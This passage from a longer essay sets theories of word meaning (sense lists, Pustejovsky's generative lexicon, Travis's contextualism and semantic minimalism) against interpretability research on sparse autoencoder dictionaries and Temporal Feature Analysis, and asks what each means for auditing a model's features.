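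They explain why with an analogy to ordinary vocabulary. If you saw a tree beside a sidewalk every day and could have only a handful of words, you might invent "sidewalktree", which saves a word in the vocabulary and a word in every description. But to describe a tree on its own, you would need another word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". You would then have as many words as if you had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", and a longer description of a plain tree. So there is pressure to use the ordinary words, even in a small vocabulary.

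The argument works only if trees sometimes appear without sidewalks. If the two always came together, no method could separate them. The theorem therefore requires that when one feature is active, any other is absent in at least a fixed share of cases. (A third theorem relaxes this requirement for hierarchies, where a text about jazz is always also about music.) Peng and colleagues draw the analogy with human vocabulary themselves, and suggest that similar pressure may help explain why nearly all languages have words for things like "knee", "river" and "red".

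In its exact form, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of m entries recovers a feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of texts in which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of those shares for every feature after the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The guarantee is fairly weak. If the shares fall with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features it is sure to cover grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary 32 times larger has a guarantee less than six times as large. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction. The theorem also assumes that the SAE has the right K, although the simulations suggest that there is some leeway.

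The atomic theory explains cases like "handbag" differently from Kilgarriff. For Kilgarriff, the boundaries between senses can change with a new corpus or a new purpose. Under the atomic theory, new training data changes which entries fit in a small dictionary, but the boundaries stay the same. If the atomic theory is right, dictionaries trained on different data should share many entries, which can be tested.

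### What the tests found

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on vectors from two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly so that a computer can search and compare texts. The vectors came from about 90 million texts, such as questions and their answers. They counted two entries as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and allowed each entry only one match.

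Most entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries (72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron) had a match in all five larger dictionaries. These figures partly depend on K, which Peng and colleagues had raised along with dictionary size. When they gave the 4,096-entry dictionaries the same K as the largest ones, the figures fell to 58.7% and 63.6%. Rarer features should be harder to recover, and in the 32,768-entry dictionaries only 48.5% and 38.9% of entries had a match in both larger sizes.

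Dictionaries with 16,384 entries, trained on different collections of texts, shared 26% to 59% of their entries. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions along which the data varies most. At most 15% of its directions matched across collections, and in most cases none did. PCA isn't a very demanding baseline, though, because its directions can rotate freely when the data varies about equally along several of them.

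I find a more specific result more convincing. The theory predicts which entries will match, namely those that are common in both collections. In a random pair of one matched and one unmatched entry, the matched one scored higher on a measure of how common it is in both collections 84% to 93% of the time.

**Hierarchies.** The third test concerns *feature splitting*, in which several narrow features replace a broad one as dictionaries grow. Kilgarriff's lexicographers face the same issue when they choose between lumping a word's uses into one sense and splitting them into several. The atomic theory predicts that a large enough dictionary will contain both the broad feature and the narrow ones, so there is no need to choose between them.

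Words beginning with "a" show the pattern in the Gemini dictionaries:

| Dictionary size | Share of "ab-" words that activate the "a" feature | Share of "ap-" words | Share of "as-" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" are active on most of these words instead of the broad feature. The largest dictionary keeps those narrow features and has the broad one again. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about pets. With room for one entry, an SAE learns roughly "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no entry is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat".

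However, the broad feature no longer vanished and returned when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. So it probably vanished more because K was too low than because the dictionary was too small. This still fits the theory, which requires the right K, but it makes the feature's return weaker evidence about dictionary size.

The largest dictionaries seem to contain several levels of generality. In the Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of a broad feature and a narrower one, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. An auditor with such a list could pick the level that suits the audit, which greatly weakens Kilgarriff's complaint about lumping and splitting.

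They also found an entry in the 4,096-entry dictionary that looks very much like a word with several senses. It was active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers films, in a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. The largest dictionary had separate entries for these.

I think the tests are good evidence that SAEs trained on these vectors find a shared core of features, but much weaker evidence for a complete and unique list. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance with thousands of dimensions, but about half of one direction's squared length is still perpendicular to the other. Many entries had no match. Other researchers have found SAE features much less stable, and in Peng and colleagues' own check with a second random seed, two Gemini dictionaries trained on the same data matched on 87% of entries at a size of 4,096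 but on only 55% at 32,768.

### What one vector per text can't show

The audits described earlier use an activation for every token, but Peng and colleagues tested vectors that each summarise a whole text. They name activations inside language models as a natural next step. Most of their texts were short, and for Nemotron they cut off anything beyond 256 tokens.

These results are evidence about whether a list exists, but not about whether its entries keep their meaning through a conversation. Matching two dictionaries shows that both contain a certain direction, but that direction could still come to indicate something else forty turns into a chat. The direction in the opposite-day experiment may always have tracked the right answer to give. Even if that were a true atomic feature, found by SAEs of every size on all kinds of data, the label "factual" would still have failed. The uniqueness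 theorem is about directions and strengths, so it can't rule out a label failing in this way.

The tests also can't detect changes in a feature's effect. An embedding is the model's final output, so there are no later layers where the same feature could have different effects.

Another limit comes from grammar. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found that SAE features contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but that no single feature corresponds to a category such as noun or verb. The information is carried by compact groups of features, which vary a lot between categories. The atomic theory has trouble explaining this, because nouns are extremely common, and if a model had one direction for "noun", the recovery principle implies that even a small dictionary should include it. Perhaps the SAEs had the wrong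 K. Or perhaps "noun" is a linguist's category that the model never represents as one thing, in which case even a complete list of the model's features would have no entry for "noun" when an analyst wanted to look it up.

### Features that don't form a dictionary

The tests above assume that a model's features add up to its activations. In *The features a model thinks in*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that this is a separate assumption that people often make without noticing. Even if each feature is a single number that one can read off along a fixed direction, the features together might not form a dictionary.

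His example is an imaginary model that represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is both a direction and a particular mixture of the fifty attributes. Some parts of the model use the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use "furriness" to work out whether someone with allergies is in trouble, or "size", which the model also uses for houses and economies. The model therefore uses all 1,050 features, counting both the animals and the attributes.

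An analyst can write the activation as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes. Each sum gives the whole activation, so adding the two gives twice the activation. Halving every strength corrects the total, but then none of the strengths equals the value that the model's circuits read. If the analyst uses only the animals, a circuit that reads "size" appears to have a thousand small connections, one for each animal. If the analyst uses only the attributes, a simple fact about elephants appears to depend on fifty attributes.

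Several commenters objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only common combinations of them. They argued that the model can't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, and that no separate "elephant" remains once the attributes are removed. Bushnaq accepts much of this. He replies that the attributes may be called the base units, but some combinations are special because circuits take those particular combinations as input, and anyone who describes the model only in attributes will struggle to find those circuits. He makes the same point about neurons.

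Bushnaq's example is consistent with the uniqueness theorem. If one animal is active at a time, the animals form a dictionary with a thousand entries and a description length of one. The attributes form a much smaller dictionary, but its description length is up to fifty, which is well over twice as long, so the theorem permits it. The animals are the unique efficient list, and an SAE with a strong enough sparsity penalty would favour them. Yet the model computes with both animals and attributes, so the most economical description of the activations can leave out some of what the model uses.

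The example is imaginary, and Bushnaq says he is guessing that such cases are common in real models. He suggests first breaking the model's weights into simple parts to find the circuits, then working out the features from the directions those parts read and write. If he is right, an auditor's dictionary could have low reconstruction error and an accurate label on every entry, but still have no entry for "size".

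## Second view: keep a smaller store and build meanings by rule

Bushnaq's imaginary model builds a thousand animals out of fifty attributes. Word meanings might similarly come from a small store of information that rules combine differently in different sentences. Pustejovsky proposed this in a 1991 article, "The Generative Lexicon", which he later expanded into a 1995 book of the same title.

One of Pustejovsky's examples is "bake". Baking a potato changes it, but baking a cake brings it into existence, so a sense enumeration lexicon has two entries for the verb. Pustejovsky keeps only the first, which is about changing something with heat, and gets the idea of creation from the noun, because a cake is the kind of thing that baking produces. In the book, he describes the general scheme as a core set of senses, each with more internal structure than in earlier theories, and rules that generate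 a larger set from them when words combine.

### What a noun's entry contains

Most earlier work had put the complexity in verbs. Pustejovsky gives nouns four kinds of information, which he calls their *qualia structure*. His entries for "novel" and "dictionary" come to roughly this:

| Role | What it records | "Novel" | "Dictionary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | What kind of thing it is | A book or disk | A book or disk |
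| Constitutive | What it is made of | A narrative | An alphabetical listing |
| Telic | What it is for | Reading | Looking things up |
| Agentive | How it comes about | Someone writes it | Someone compiles it |

The entry also records what type of event each activity is. Reading a novel, like walking home, is a *transition*, which ends in a new state. Looking things up, like walking about, is a *process*, which has no built-in end.

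### How coercion works

The verb in "John began a novel" requires an event, because people begin activities, but a novel is a thing. Pustejovsky's solution is *type coercion*, an operation that converts a verb's argument to the type the verb requires if it isn't that type already.

Suppose a verb α takes inputs of type b, and its argument β has type c. The rule is:

1. If c and b are the same type, combine them directly to get α(β).
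2. If they differ, look for an operation σ, among those available to β, that turns β into something of type b. If there is one, the result is α(σ(β)).
3. If there is none, the combination is an error.

For "novel", two of the available operations return the telic and agentive events:

telic(novel) = reading the novel

agentive(novel) = writing the novel

"Begin" can't apply to the novel itself, so the rule goes to step 2 and produces two results:

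begin(John, telic(novel)) = John began to read the novel

begin(John, agentive(novel)) = John began to write the novel

The sentence therefore has two readings, even though "begin" and "novel" have only one entry each. "Began the book" works the same way. "Mary began a rock" is odd because the entry for "rock" has no suitable event, so the rule stops at step 3.

Pustejovsky accepts that a context can suggest any number of other readings. For example, if John is a translator, he may have begun translating the novel. Pustejovsky claims only that the entry supplies a finite number of default readings. He leaves the listener's preference among those defaults to other parts of a theory.

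More surprisingly, the theory predicts that "Mary began a dictionary" means she began to compile one, not to use one, because Pustejovsky's "begin" requires a transition and looking things up is a process. People do seem likely to read the sentence that way, but the explanation has a gap. "Begin" can take a process when the sentence names it, as in "Mary began to use the dictionary". Pustejovsky also says, in discussing "bake", that processes can generally shift to transitions, but he doesn't explain why the shift is unavailable here. Ordinary knowledge that people rarely read a dictionary from beginning to end would give the same result without event types.

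### Why lists grow

Adjectives are also hard to cover with a list of senses. Boguraev and Pustejovsky, in *Lexical Ambiguity and The Role of Knowledge Representation in Lexicon Design*, try listing the senses of "fast". A fast car moves quickly, a fast typist performs an act quickly, and a fast book takes little time to read, which makes at least three senses. None of them fits "a fast motorway", which is one where traffic moves quickly. A fourth entry would cover motorways, but they argue that no finite list will cover every new use.

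In the generative lexicon, "fast" has one sense, which applies to the activity listed as the noun's purpose (its "telic role"). The same sense therefore describes a car that can be driven quickly, a typist who types quickly and a motorway that allows quick travel.

Boguraev and Pustejovsky say their model greatly reduces the size of the lexicon. In an invented example with 20 verbs that behave like "begin" and 500 nouns that each have two typical events, a list of every combination has 20 × 500 × 2 = 20,000 readings. The generative lexicon stores 500 × 2 = 1,000 events and 20 verb entries. Adding another verb adds 1,000 readings to the list, but only one entry to the generative lexicon.

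This comparison overstates the generative lexicon's advantage, because a sensible lexicographer wouldn't write separate entries for beginning to read a novel and beginning to read a letter. If the 500 nouns share 50 kinds of event, the dictionary needs only 1,000 verb senses (20 × 50), plus a record of which nouns go with which event. Nirenburg and Raskin's reply also applies here, since a program could use the rule to write all 20,000 readings in advance.

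A smaller store matters more to someone who has to check the entries. A reviewer could read 1,020 entries in a few days, while 20,000 would take months. But the reviewer would also have to check the rule, whose mistakes don't appear in any entry. If the rule gave the wrong result for 1% of the 20,000 combinations, 200 meanings would be wrong even though every entry was right.

### "The book is heavy but interesting"

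A word can be used in two senses at once. In "The book is heavy but interesting", "heavy" describes the physical copy and "interesting" describes the text. A list of senses assumes that context selects one of them, but neither sense here fits both adjectives. One could add a third sense for an object together with its text, but "newspaper", "letter" and "diary" would need the same addition.

In a similar case from the 1991 article, "door" can mean a physical object, which one can paint, or an opening, which one can walk through. Pustejovsky puts both meanings in a single entry, the object in the formal role and the opening in the constitutive role, and the rest of the sentence determines which one matters. He says in a footnote that such nouns refer to either the object or the opening, but not both. That seems too strict, because "Mary painted the door and then walked through it" is fine.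 The 1995 book adds *dot objects*, a category for nouns like "book" that belong to two types at once, so that "heavy" can apply to one and "interesting" to the other.

This is a good objection to choosing one sense from a list, but a much weaker one to a dictionary of features, because features for a physical object and for a text can be active together on the same word. The dictionary's description still doesn't show which feature goes with which adjective.

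### Fodor and Lepore's objection

In *The Emptiness of the Lexicon* (2001), the philosophers Fodor and Lepore reject the argument that words need complex entries to take on new meanings. They defend a form of *lexical atomism*, the view that a word's meaning has no parts. On this view, "dog" simply means dog, and whatever else people know about dogs is not part of the word's meaning.

The AI researcher Yorick Wilks had long built language systems with rules like Pustejovsky's. In *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, he answers two of Fodor and Lepore's arguments in detail. The first is that "bake" must be ambiguous. One can put an existing cake in the oven, just as one can a potato, so they argue that "bake a cake" is ambiguous, and that the ambiguity must come from "bake" because "cake" has only one meaning. Wilks replies that nobody calls warming up a cake "baking" it, and that "a baked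 potato" is normal English while "a baked cake" isn't.

Wilks is right about reheated cakes, but frozen pizza is a better example for Fodor and Lepore. Someone who bakes a frozen pizza doesn't create it, even though a pizza is as much a product of baking as a cake is. Pustejovsky could reasonably answer that creation is only the default reading, but then the entries for "bake" and "pizza" don't determine whether someone made a particular pizza or only heated it.

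Their second argument is about which rules are allowed. According to Wilks, they accept that an entry can expand a word into something more complex, but only if the expansion ignores the content of neighbouring words. They would expand "John wants a beer" into "John wants to have a beer", and would use the same expansion whatever John wants. Wilks prefers a rule that draws on what people normally do with the thing wanted, so the sentence means that John wants to drink the beer.

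Wilks objects that "have" only appears to mean the same thing each time. To have a beer is to possess or drink it, but to have a rest isn't to possess anything, so anyone applying the uniform rule still has to interpret "have" in each case. He also points out that neither rule is a valid deduction, since John could want a beer for a stew.

Pustejovsky also replied to Fodor and Lepore, first in 1998. In *Generativity and Explanation in Semantics* (2001), he accuses them of misreading his theory in substance and detail, and of taking an unconstructive view of the study of meaning in general. He says his framework, unlike theirs, addresses the difficult empirical questions, such as how a word's meaning changes with context and how new senses arise when words combine.

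That is a fair complaint about atomism as a research programme, but it doesn't show that the knowledge belongs in the dictionary entry. An atomist can say that "John began a novel" means only that he began doing something with a novel, and that listeners work out the rest from what they know about novels, which would produce the same default readings. Wilks doesn't think it matters much where the knowledge is stored, and denies that there is a firm line between a lexical entry and knowledge of the world.

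So Fodor and Lepore successfully challenge the claim that entries must be complex. Their restriction on rules is much less convincing, because some process has to use the fact that novels are for reading, wherever people store it. Both sides' examples also suggest that knowing what a word will contribute to a sentence requires its entry, the rule, the neighbouring words, and sometimes facts that none of these supply.

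### Why SAE training ignores the neighbours

A standard SAE has no rule that uses neighbouring words, because it treats each position separately. Lubana and colleagues argue that this amounts to a false assumption about language. Their work is the closest counterpart in interpretability to Pustejovsky's generative lexicon, although they don't invoke him and draw mainly on computational neuroscience.

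Let x₁ to x_T be the activations at successive positions in a text, let z_t be the list of feature strengths at position t, and let D be the dictionary. SAE training makes this sum small:

(‖x₁ − Dz₁‖² + λR(z₁)) + … + (‖x_T − Dz_T‖² + λR(z_T))

R is the sparsity penalty. One can also read the sum as a search for the most probable strengths given the activations. In that reading, the reconstruction errors measure how well the strengths account for the activations, and the penalties express a *prior*, meaning how probable each set of strengths was before anyone looked at the activations. Adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the prior is

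P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

A product with one factor for each position means the positions are independent, like separate rolls of a die. The factors are also identical, so using an SAE amounts to assuming that about as many features are active at the 500th token as at the fifth.

Feature strengths at neighbouring positions can still be related, because neighbouring activations often resemble each other and the SAE then tends to describe them with similar features. But training doesn't reward consistency. If two descriptions fit ten successive words of a recipe equally well at the same penalty, using one of them throughout gives the same loss as alternating between them.

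### How much the context accounts for

Lubana and colleagues tested the assumption on two language models. They first estimated how many independent ways the activations at a given position vary from text to text. This number rose steadily with position, so there is more to describe later in a text. In artificial data whose statistics didn't change over time, the number stayed nearly constant.

They then approximated each activation as closely as they could by adding and subtracting multiples of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, this gave the figure of up to 80%.

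Part of this figure could be due to chance. Activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, contain 2,304 numbers, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random activation. The matching procedure also uses the activation it is meant to match as input. When Lubana and colleagues trained a module to build activations from the context by a learned rule, it explained only 29% of the variance on stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text, though these results are still far from what we would expect under independence.

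### Support switching

If a text contains more than the SAE's active features can describe, the set of active features (the "support") can change abruptly while the activation changes smoothly. Lubana and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call *support switching*.

The proposition applies to activations that lie on a smooth curve or surface, with m dimensions around some activation x, and to an SAE that may use K features at a time. If K is no larger than m and the reconstruction error is low, the SAE uses different sets of features to describe some activations that are close to x and to each other.

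Suppose, for example, that an activation consists of two numbers and moves round a circle of radius 1 as a text goes through the days of the week. A circle is a curve, so m is 1. Let the SAE use one feature at a time, with no offset. If the activation is at an angle θ from the feature's direction, the smallest possible squared error is sin²θ. To keep this below 0.01, θ has to stay under about 5.7 degrees. Each feature then covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so covering the whole circle takes 32 features.

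If the SAE can use two features at a time (K = 2), four directions (right, up, left and down) reproduce every point exactly. So a dictionary with 32 entries and one with four can describe the same circle, and the difference in size comes entirely from K. Someone labeling the 32 entries might well find plausible names for them, such as "late Monday". Lubana and colleagues think this effect of K may be one cause of feature splitting.

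An auditor could also misread a feature that turns off between one token and the next. The model might have dropped the concept, or the model's activation might have crossed a boundary that exists only in the dictionary. This is another reason not to treat an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent.

How often this happens depends on whether K is too small. Many SAEs don't strictly limit the number of features at each position, so they can use more where the activation is harder to describe, though the penalty discourages each extra feature equally at every position. The proposition gives no estimate of how many switches in a real SAE have this cause.

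### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, divides each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. (In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Lubana and colleagues call the method a Temporal SAE.) It works in three steps:

1. An encoder converts the current activation and all the earlier ones into lists of strengths.
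2. An attention module, which is a standard component of language models, compares the current list with each earlier one and uses the results to take a weighted average of the earlier lists. This average, z_p, is the predictable code.
3. The method subtracts Dz_p from the activation, and an ordinary SAE describes what is left with a few active features. These strengths, z_n, are the new code.

Training makes the following small, averaged over positions:

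‖x − D(z_p + z_n)‖² + λR(z_n)

The predictable code and the new code use the same dictionary, but the sparsity penalty applies only to the new code, so the predictable code can have many active entries. The independence assumption now covers only the new information, and Lubana and colleagues say that even this narrower assumption may be false.

Calling the first part "predictable" is slightly inaccurate. The current activation helps choose the weights in step 2, so some information about the current token can affect the prediction.

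### What the tests found

Lubana and colleagues trained their method and three kinds of SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. Their method reconstructed activations about as well as the best SAE. It explained 73% of the variance on stories, compared with 72% for the SAE, and both explained 79% on web text and 75% on code.

The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance on its own, while the new part explained 64% to 66%. The context seems to supply a large, slowly changing background, and most of the differences between activations are in the new part.

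To test this directly, they separated the activations over a text into slow and fast changes and compared each with the codes. The scores run from 0 for unrelated to 1 for a perfect match:

| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Three ordinary SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

The ordinary SAEs capture both slow and fast changes, but more of the fast ones. The result for the predictable code is less impressive than it looks, because an average over earlier positions usually changes slowly whatever the text is about.

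The same problem affects two other tests. In 50 stories that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote with clear event boundaries, the predictable codes for two tokens were much more alike if the tokens came from the same event. In 1,000 chats, the predictable code separated the user's words from the assistant's and followed a smooth path through the conversation. That path scored about 2 for twistiness, compared with 25 to 30 for SAEs. Averaging explains some of that smoothness. The separation of speakers is more informative, particularly because Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a version of Gemma that wasn't a chatbot.

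**Garden-path sentences.** Lubana and colleagues also tested 50 sentences that invite a misreading, as "The old man the boat" does, and 50 controls that don't, such as "The sailors man the boat". A language model reads from left to right, and in the first example the words up to "man" don't yet show that "man" is the verb. They reasoned that the activation there should fit both readings, so the similarity between the codes for subject and verb should be about the same in both kinds of sentence. The similarity was about the same for the predictable code but varied a great deal for the SAE codes.

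This could mean that the code keeps both readings open or that it barely distinguishes the two kinds of sentence, and the comparison can't show which.

The strongest test uses meanings that exist only in the context. The researchers placed familiar words, such as "apple" and "car", at the nodes of a small network and wrote out a 500-token random walk through it. Given enough of the walk, a language model begins to predict the neighbours of the current word, even though nothing in its training linked those words. The predictable code clearly reproduced the network's layout, while the SAE codes reproduced it only partly.

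They then replaced the model's representation of the last word with the code for a different node. With the predictable code, the model's predictions moved to the new node's neighbours for four of the nine nodes. None of the other codes achieved this. Averaging alone doesn't explain this result, because the edit changed the model's predictions. But the edit failed for the other five nodes, and the task is very artificial.

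The method has practical limits too. In Llama models, training often failed because the new part came to dominate, until Lubana and colleagues changed how the SAE in step 3 selects its active features. At a layer about 81% of the way through a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that deep layers discard context that isn't needed for the next prediction. If so, ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better.

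### Where the likeness ends

Pustejovsky's account and Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis both combine a fixed store with a rule that uses the surrounding words. In Pustejovsky's account, the rule interprets "began a novel" as began reading or writing it, taking those activities from the entry for "novel". In Temporal Feature Analysis, the rule computes the predictable part of an activation from earlier activations.

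However, Pustejovsky's rule applies only when types clash, and it produces a reading that a person can state and dispute, such as "John began to read the novel". The attention module runs at every position and produces a weighted average. Its entries have no roles like "what it is for", so a reader has no way to tell why the context contributed what it did. The method also doesn't make the dictionary smaller.

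The two rules also have different purposes. Pustejovsky's is meant to explain how a meaning arises. Temporal Feature Analysis divides up an activation recorded after the model has already combined "began" with "novel". If the model has a rule like coercion, it is in the weights, which the method doesn't examine.

For an auditor, the most important difference between the two codes is that Lubana and colleagues label only the new one. They found that the usual labeling procedure works on it, identifying features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. They study the predictable code through similarity maps and plots. An auditor could therefore read labels for what each token adds, but not for the background that the model carries forward from the rest of the conversation.

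## Third view: no standing entry settles what is meant, and the minimalist answer

In both a list of senses and a generative lexicon, stored entries, perhaps with a rule for combining them, are supposed to settle what a word contributes to a sentence. The philosopher Charles Travis denies that they do. He accepts that "green" means the same thing every time someone uses it, but he thinks this meaning leaves open which things count as green. Two people can therefore say the same sentence about the same object, with one speaking truly and the other falsely.

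### The painted leaves

Travis's best-known example is about Pia, whose Japanese maple has reddish-brown leaves. She paints them green. A friend decorating a stage set asks whether she has any green leaves, and Pia says "Yes, the leaves on my tree are green", which seems true. Then a friend who studies the chemistry of green leaves asks the same question, and the same answer seems false. The leaves haven't changed in the meantime, and "green" isn't obviously ambiguous the way "bank" is.

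In *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, Hansen points out a flaw in Travis's original wording. Pia says "green now" on the first occasion and only "green" on the second, so the difference in truth could come from the words. The version above, which Hansen tested with Emmanuel Chemla, removes the difference in wording.

Separate dictionary entries for "green on the surface" and "green by nature" would still leave some cases unsettled. Davies, in *Communicating by doing something else*, lists kettles that raise a similar problem for "black": an aluminium one covered in soot, a cast-iron one glowing in the heat, and a cast-iron one with white enamel on the inside. An entry for "black on the surface" doesn't settle whether soot is part of the surface, and an entry that did would leave other cases open. A rule like Pustejovsky's doesn't help either, because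 it works on the words in the sentence. Pia uses the same words both times, but her friend wants the leaves for a different reason.

Travis holds that Pia says whatever a reasonable judge would take her to be saying, given what she and her friend are doing. Hansen adds that no finite list of contextual factors captures what such a judge would consider, so nobody could write them all into a lexicon. Travis does allow exceptions. For example, it's hard to think of an occasion when it would be false to call the number four even.

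The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* groups Travis with philosophers who think conventional meanings don't exist. But Hansen and Davies both report that he accepts that words have constant meanings and denies only that these meanings determine truth.

### Testing the judgements

The example works only if people judge it as Travis does, but Travis tells his readers what to judge, which can influence their judgment. The philosopher J. L. Austin described someone in a hurry driving over a child's go-cart, and said the driver did it intentionally but not deliberately. People's reactions reversed when Hansen and Chemla gave them the story with the opposite verdict. People who read it with no verdict didn't agree with Austin.

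Hansen and Chemla then tested examples in Travis's style, in random order and with no verdict attached. They paired each of the two occasions with both an affirmative and a negative sentence, so some people judged "the leaves on my tree aren't green". They found a general preference for affirmative sentences, which this design let them separate from the effect of the occasion. They also ran a separate analysis of the first example of each type that a person saw, in case the effect appeared only when people could compare two occasions.

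Travis's judgements held up. The occasion changed people's answers about colour words, about a weight, and about whether there is "milk in the refrigerator" when the only milk is a puddle at the bottom. The puddle counts if someone was supposed to clean the refrigerator, but not if someone wants milk for coffee. These effects appeared even on first encounters. The effect for "know", which other philosophers consider a central case, was weaker and disappeared on first encounters.

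So the painted-leaves effect is probably not an artefact of how Travis tells the story. But the experiment measured judgements about whether Pia spoke truly, and those judgements could depend on something other than the meaning of her sentence.

### Filling a slot and altering a meaning unasked

Everyone in this debate agrees that context matters for some words. Someone who says "that guest is thirsty" hasn't said anything definite until the hearer knows which guest. François Recanati, another leading contextualist, calls this *saturation*, in which context fills a slot that the word provides.

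He contrasts it with *modulation*, in which context alters a meaning although nothing in the sentence asks for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his three types:

- **Enrichment** narrows a meaning. "Anna has nothing to wear" usually means that she has nothing suitable for the occasion.
- **Loosening** widens one. An ATM can "swallow" a credit card without having a throat.
- **Transfer** replaces one meaning with another. When a waiter says "the ham sandwich left without paying", the subject is a customer.

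A hearer can tell from a slot what kind of information to look for. "That" has a slot for an object, so someone who can't identify the object knows what is missing. "Ham sandwich" has no such slot, so a hearer who looked up both words could take the sentence literally and never notice the mistake.

Some philosophers, called *indexicalists*, argue that hidden slots in sentences explain the apparent cases of modulation. If George is on the phone about the weather in London and says "It's raining", he says that it is raining in London, though he names no place. Indexicalists argue that the sentence has an unpronounced slot for a location. They cite "Whenever Bob lights a cigarette, it rains", which can mean that it rains wherever Bob is at the time. The place then varies from one cigarette to the next, and they argue that this is possible only if the grammar has a variable for the place. Recanati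 replies that "whenever Bob lights a cigarette" may introduce that variable, so the longer sentence doesn't show that "It's raining" has one on its own.

The indexicalists also have a good objection to modulation, raised by Jason Stanley. If context can alter meanings freely, it isn't clear why "Everyone likes Sally" can never mean that everyone likes Sally and her mother. Stanley thinks contextualists need to explain what limits these changes. Indexicalists can explain the limits with slots, because context can only fill the slots a sentence already has.

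### Character: a constant rule with varying results

The best-understood slots belong to words like "I". Kaplan (1989), in *Demonstratives*, explains them by separating two kinds of meaning. The *content* of an expression is what it contributes to what someone says on a particular occasion. Its *character* is the rule, set by convention, that determines the content in each context:

character: context → content

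content: circumstance → truth value (for a sentence)

The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Suppose Ann says "I was insulted yesterday" on Tuesday, and Ben says the same words on Wednesday. The sentence has the same character both times, but Ann has said that she was insulted on Monday, and Ben has said that he was insulted on Tuesday.

The two steps have to stay in order. To ask whether what Ann said would have been true if Monday had gone differently, we keep Ann and Monday fixed and change the rest. Applying the rule for "I" again inside the imagined situation would be a mistake, because someone else might be speaking there.

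Kaplan's notion of character shows that a word's meaning can stay constant while what it picks out varies, without ambiguity or extra entries. Conversely, saying the same thing can require a word with a different meaning. Someone who says "today" on Tuesday has to switch to "yesterday" to say the same thing on Wednesday. Knowing the rule for a word also isn't enough to know what the word refers to. Kaplan notes that one can hear "I" twice and not know whether it refers to the same person.

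On Kaplan's account, words without such slots have a fixed character, which gives the same content in every context. As Davies explains, Travis denies that the meaning of "green" is a character at all, fixed or variable. On his view, no rule takes features of the context and returns what counts as green.

Kaplan thought that people couldn't learn a language or communicate in it without characters. Davies argues that this doesn't follow, because the activity in which people use an expression could give it a content that no convention fixes. The decorator, for instance, can work out what Pia is saying from the fact that they are discussing a stage set. We can always list the contexts in which people have used a word and what it picked out in each, but Davies argues that such a list can't serve as a character, because it only summarizes past use and a character has to guide future use.

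### Dropping stored meanings altogether

In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2024) follows Recanati in distinguishing three strengths of contextualism. An ordinary contextualist thinks context can alter what any expression contributes, but may not always do so. A *radical contextualist* thinks context must always help determine what an expression contributes, because a stored meaning is the wrong kind of thing to be part of what someone says. A *meaning eliminativist* thinks there are no stored word meanings.

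The eliminativist still has to explain how people understand words. One proposal, which Recanati takes from the psychologist Douglas Hintzman, is that hearers rely on memories of earlier uses. Someone who hears "red hair" remembers other occasions on which people said "red", and works out what the word means here from those memories, without using an entry for "red". The philosopher Agustín Rayo instead associates each expression with a "grab-bag" of memories, mental images and general knowledge.

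This view is appealing because nobody has to say what all uses of a word share. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "red", which applies to cars, hair, foliage, rashes, lights and apples. It's hard to find a meaning common to all these uses, and just as hard to explain how context would turn such a thin meaning into the specific meaning of each use.

But *Partial meaning eliminativism and literalness* points out that eliminativism undermines the distinction between literal and non-literal uses, since if a word has no standing meaning, its uses have nothing to depart from. Thuns thinks the unqualified view has little appeal and defends only a partial version. The unqualified view would also be the worst one for anyone who wants to check meanings one by one, because there would be no entries to check, only a growing record of uses.

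### The minimalist answer

In *A Tall Tale*, Cappelen and Lepore defend nearly the opposite position, *semantic minimalism*. They think context affects the content of a sentence only through a few obvious words, such as "I", "here", "now" and "that". Once those words and the tense are fixed, a sentence has the same content whoever utters it. "The leaves are green" is true if and only if the leaves are green, whether Pia is talking to a decorator or a chemist.

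Minimalists can still accept that Pia tells her friends different things, because they separate the content of a sentence from what a speaker says by uttering it. They think contextualists confuse the two. They also think a speaker says indefinitely many things at once with any utterance, depending on the speaker, the audience and even the people who report it later. On this view, Hansen and Chemla's participants were judging what Pia said, so their answers are poor evidence about the sentence's content.

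#### Why communication needs something shared

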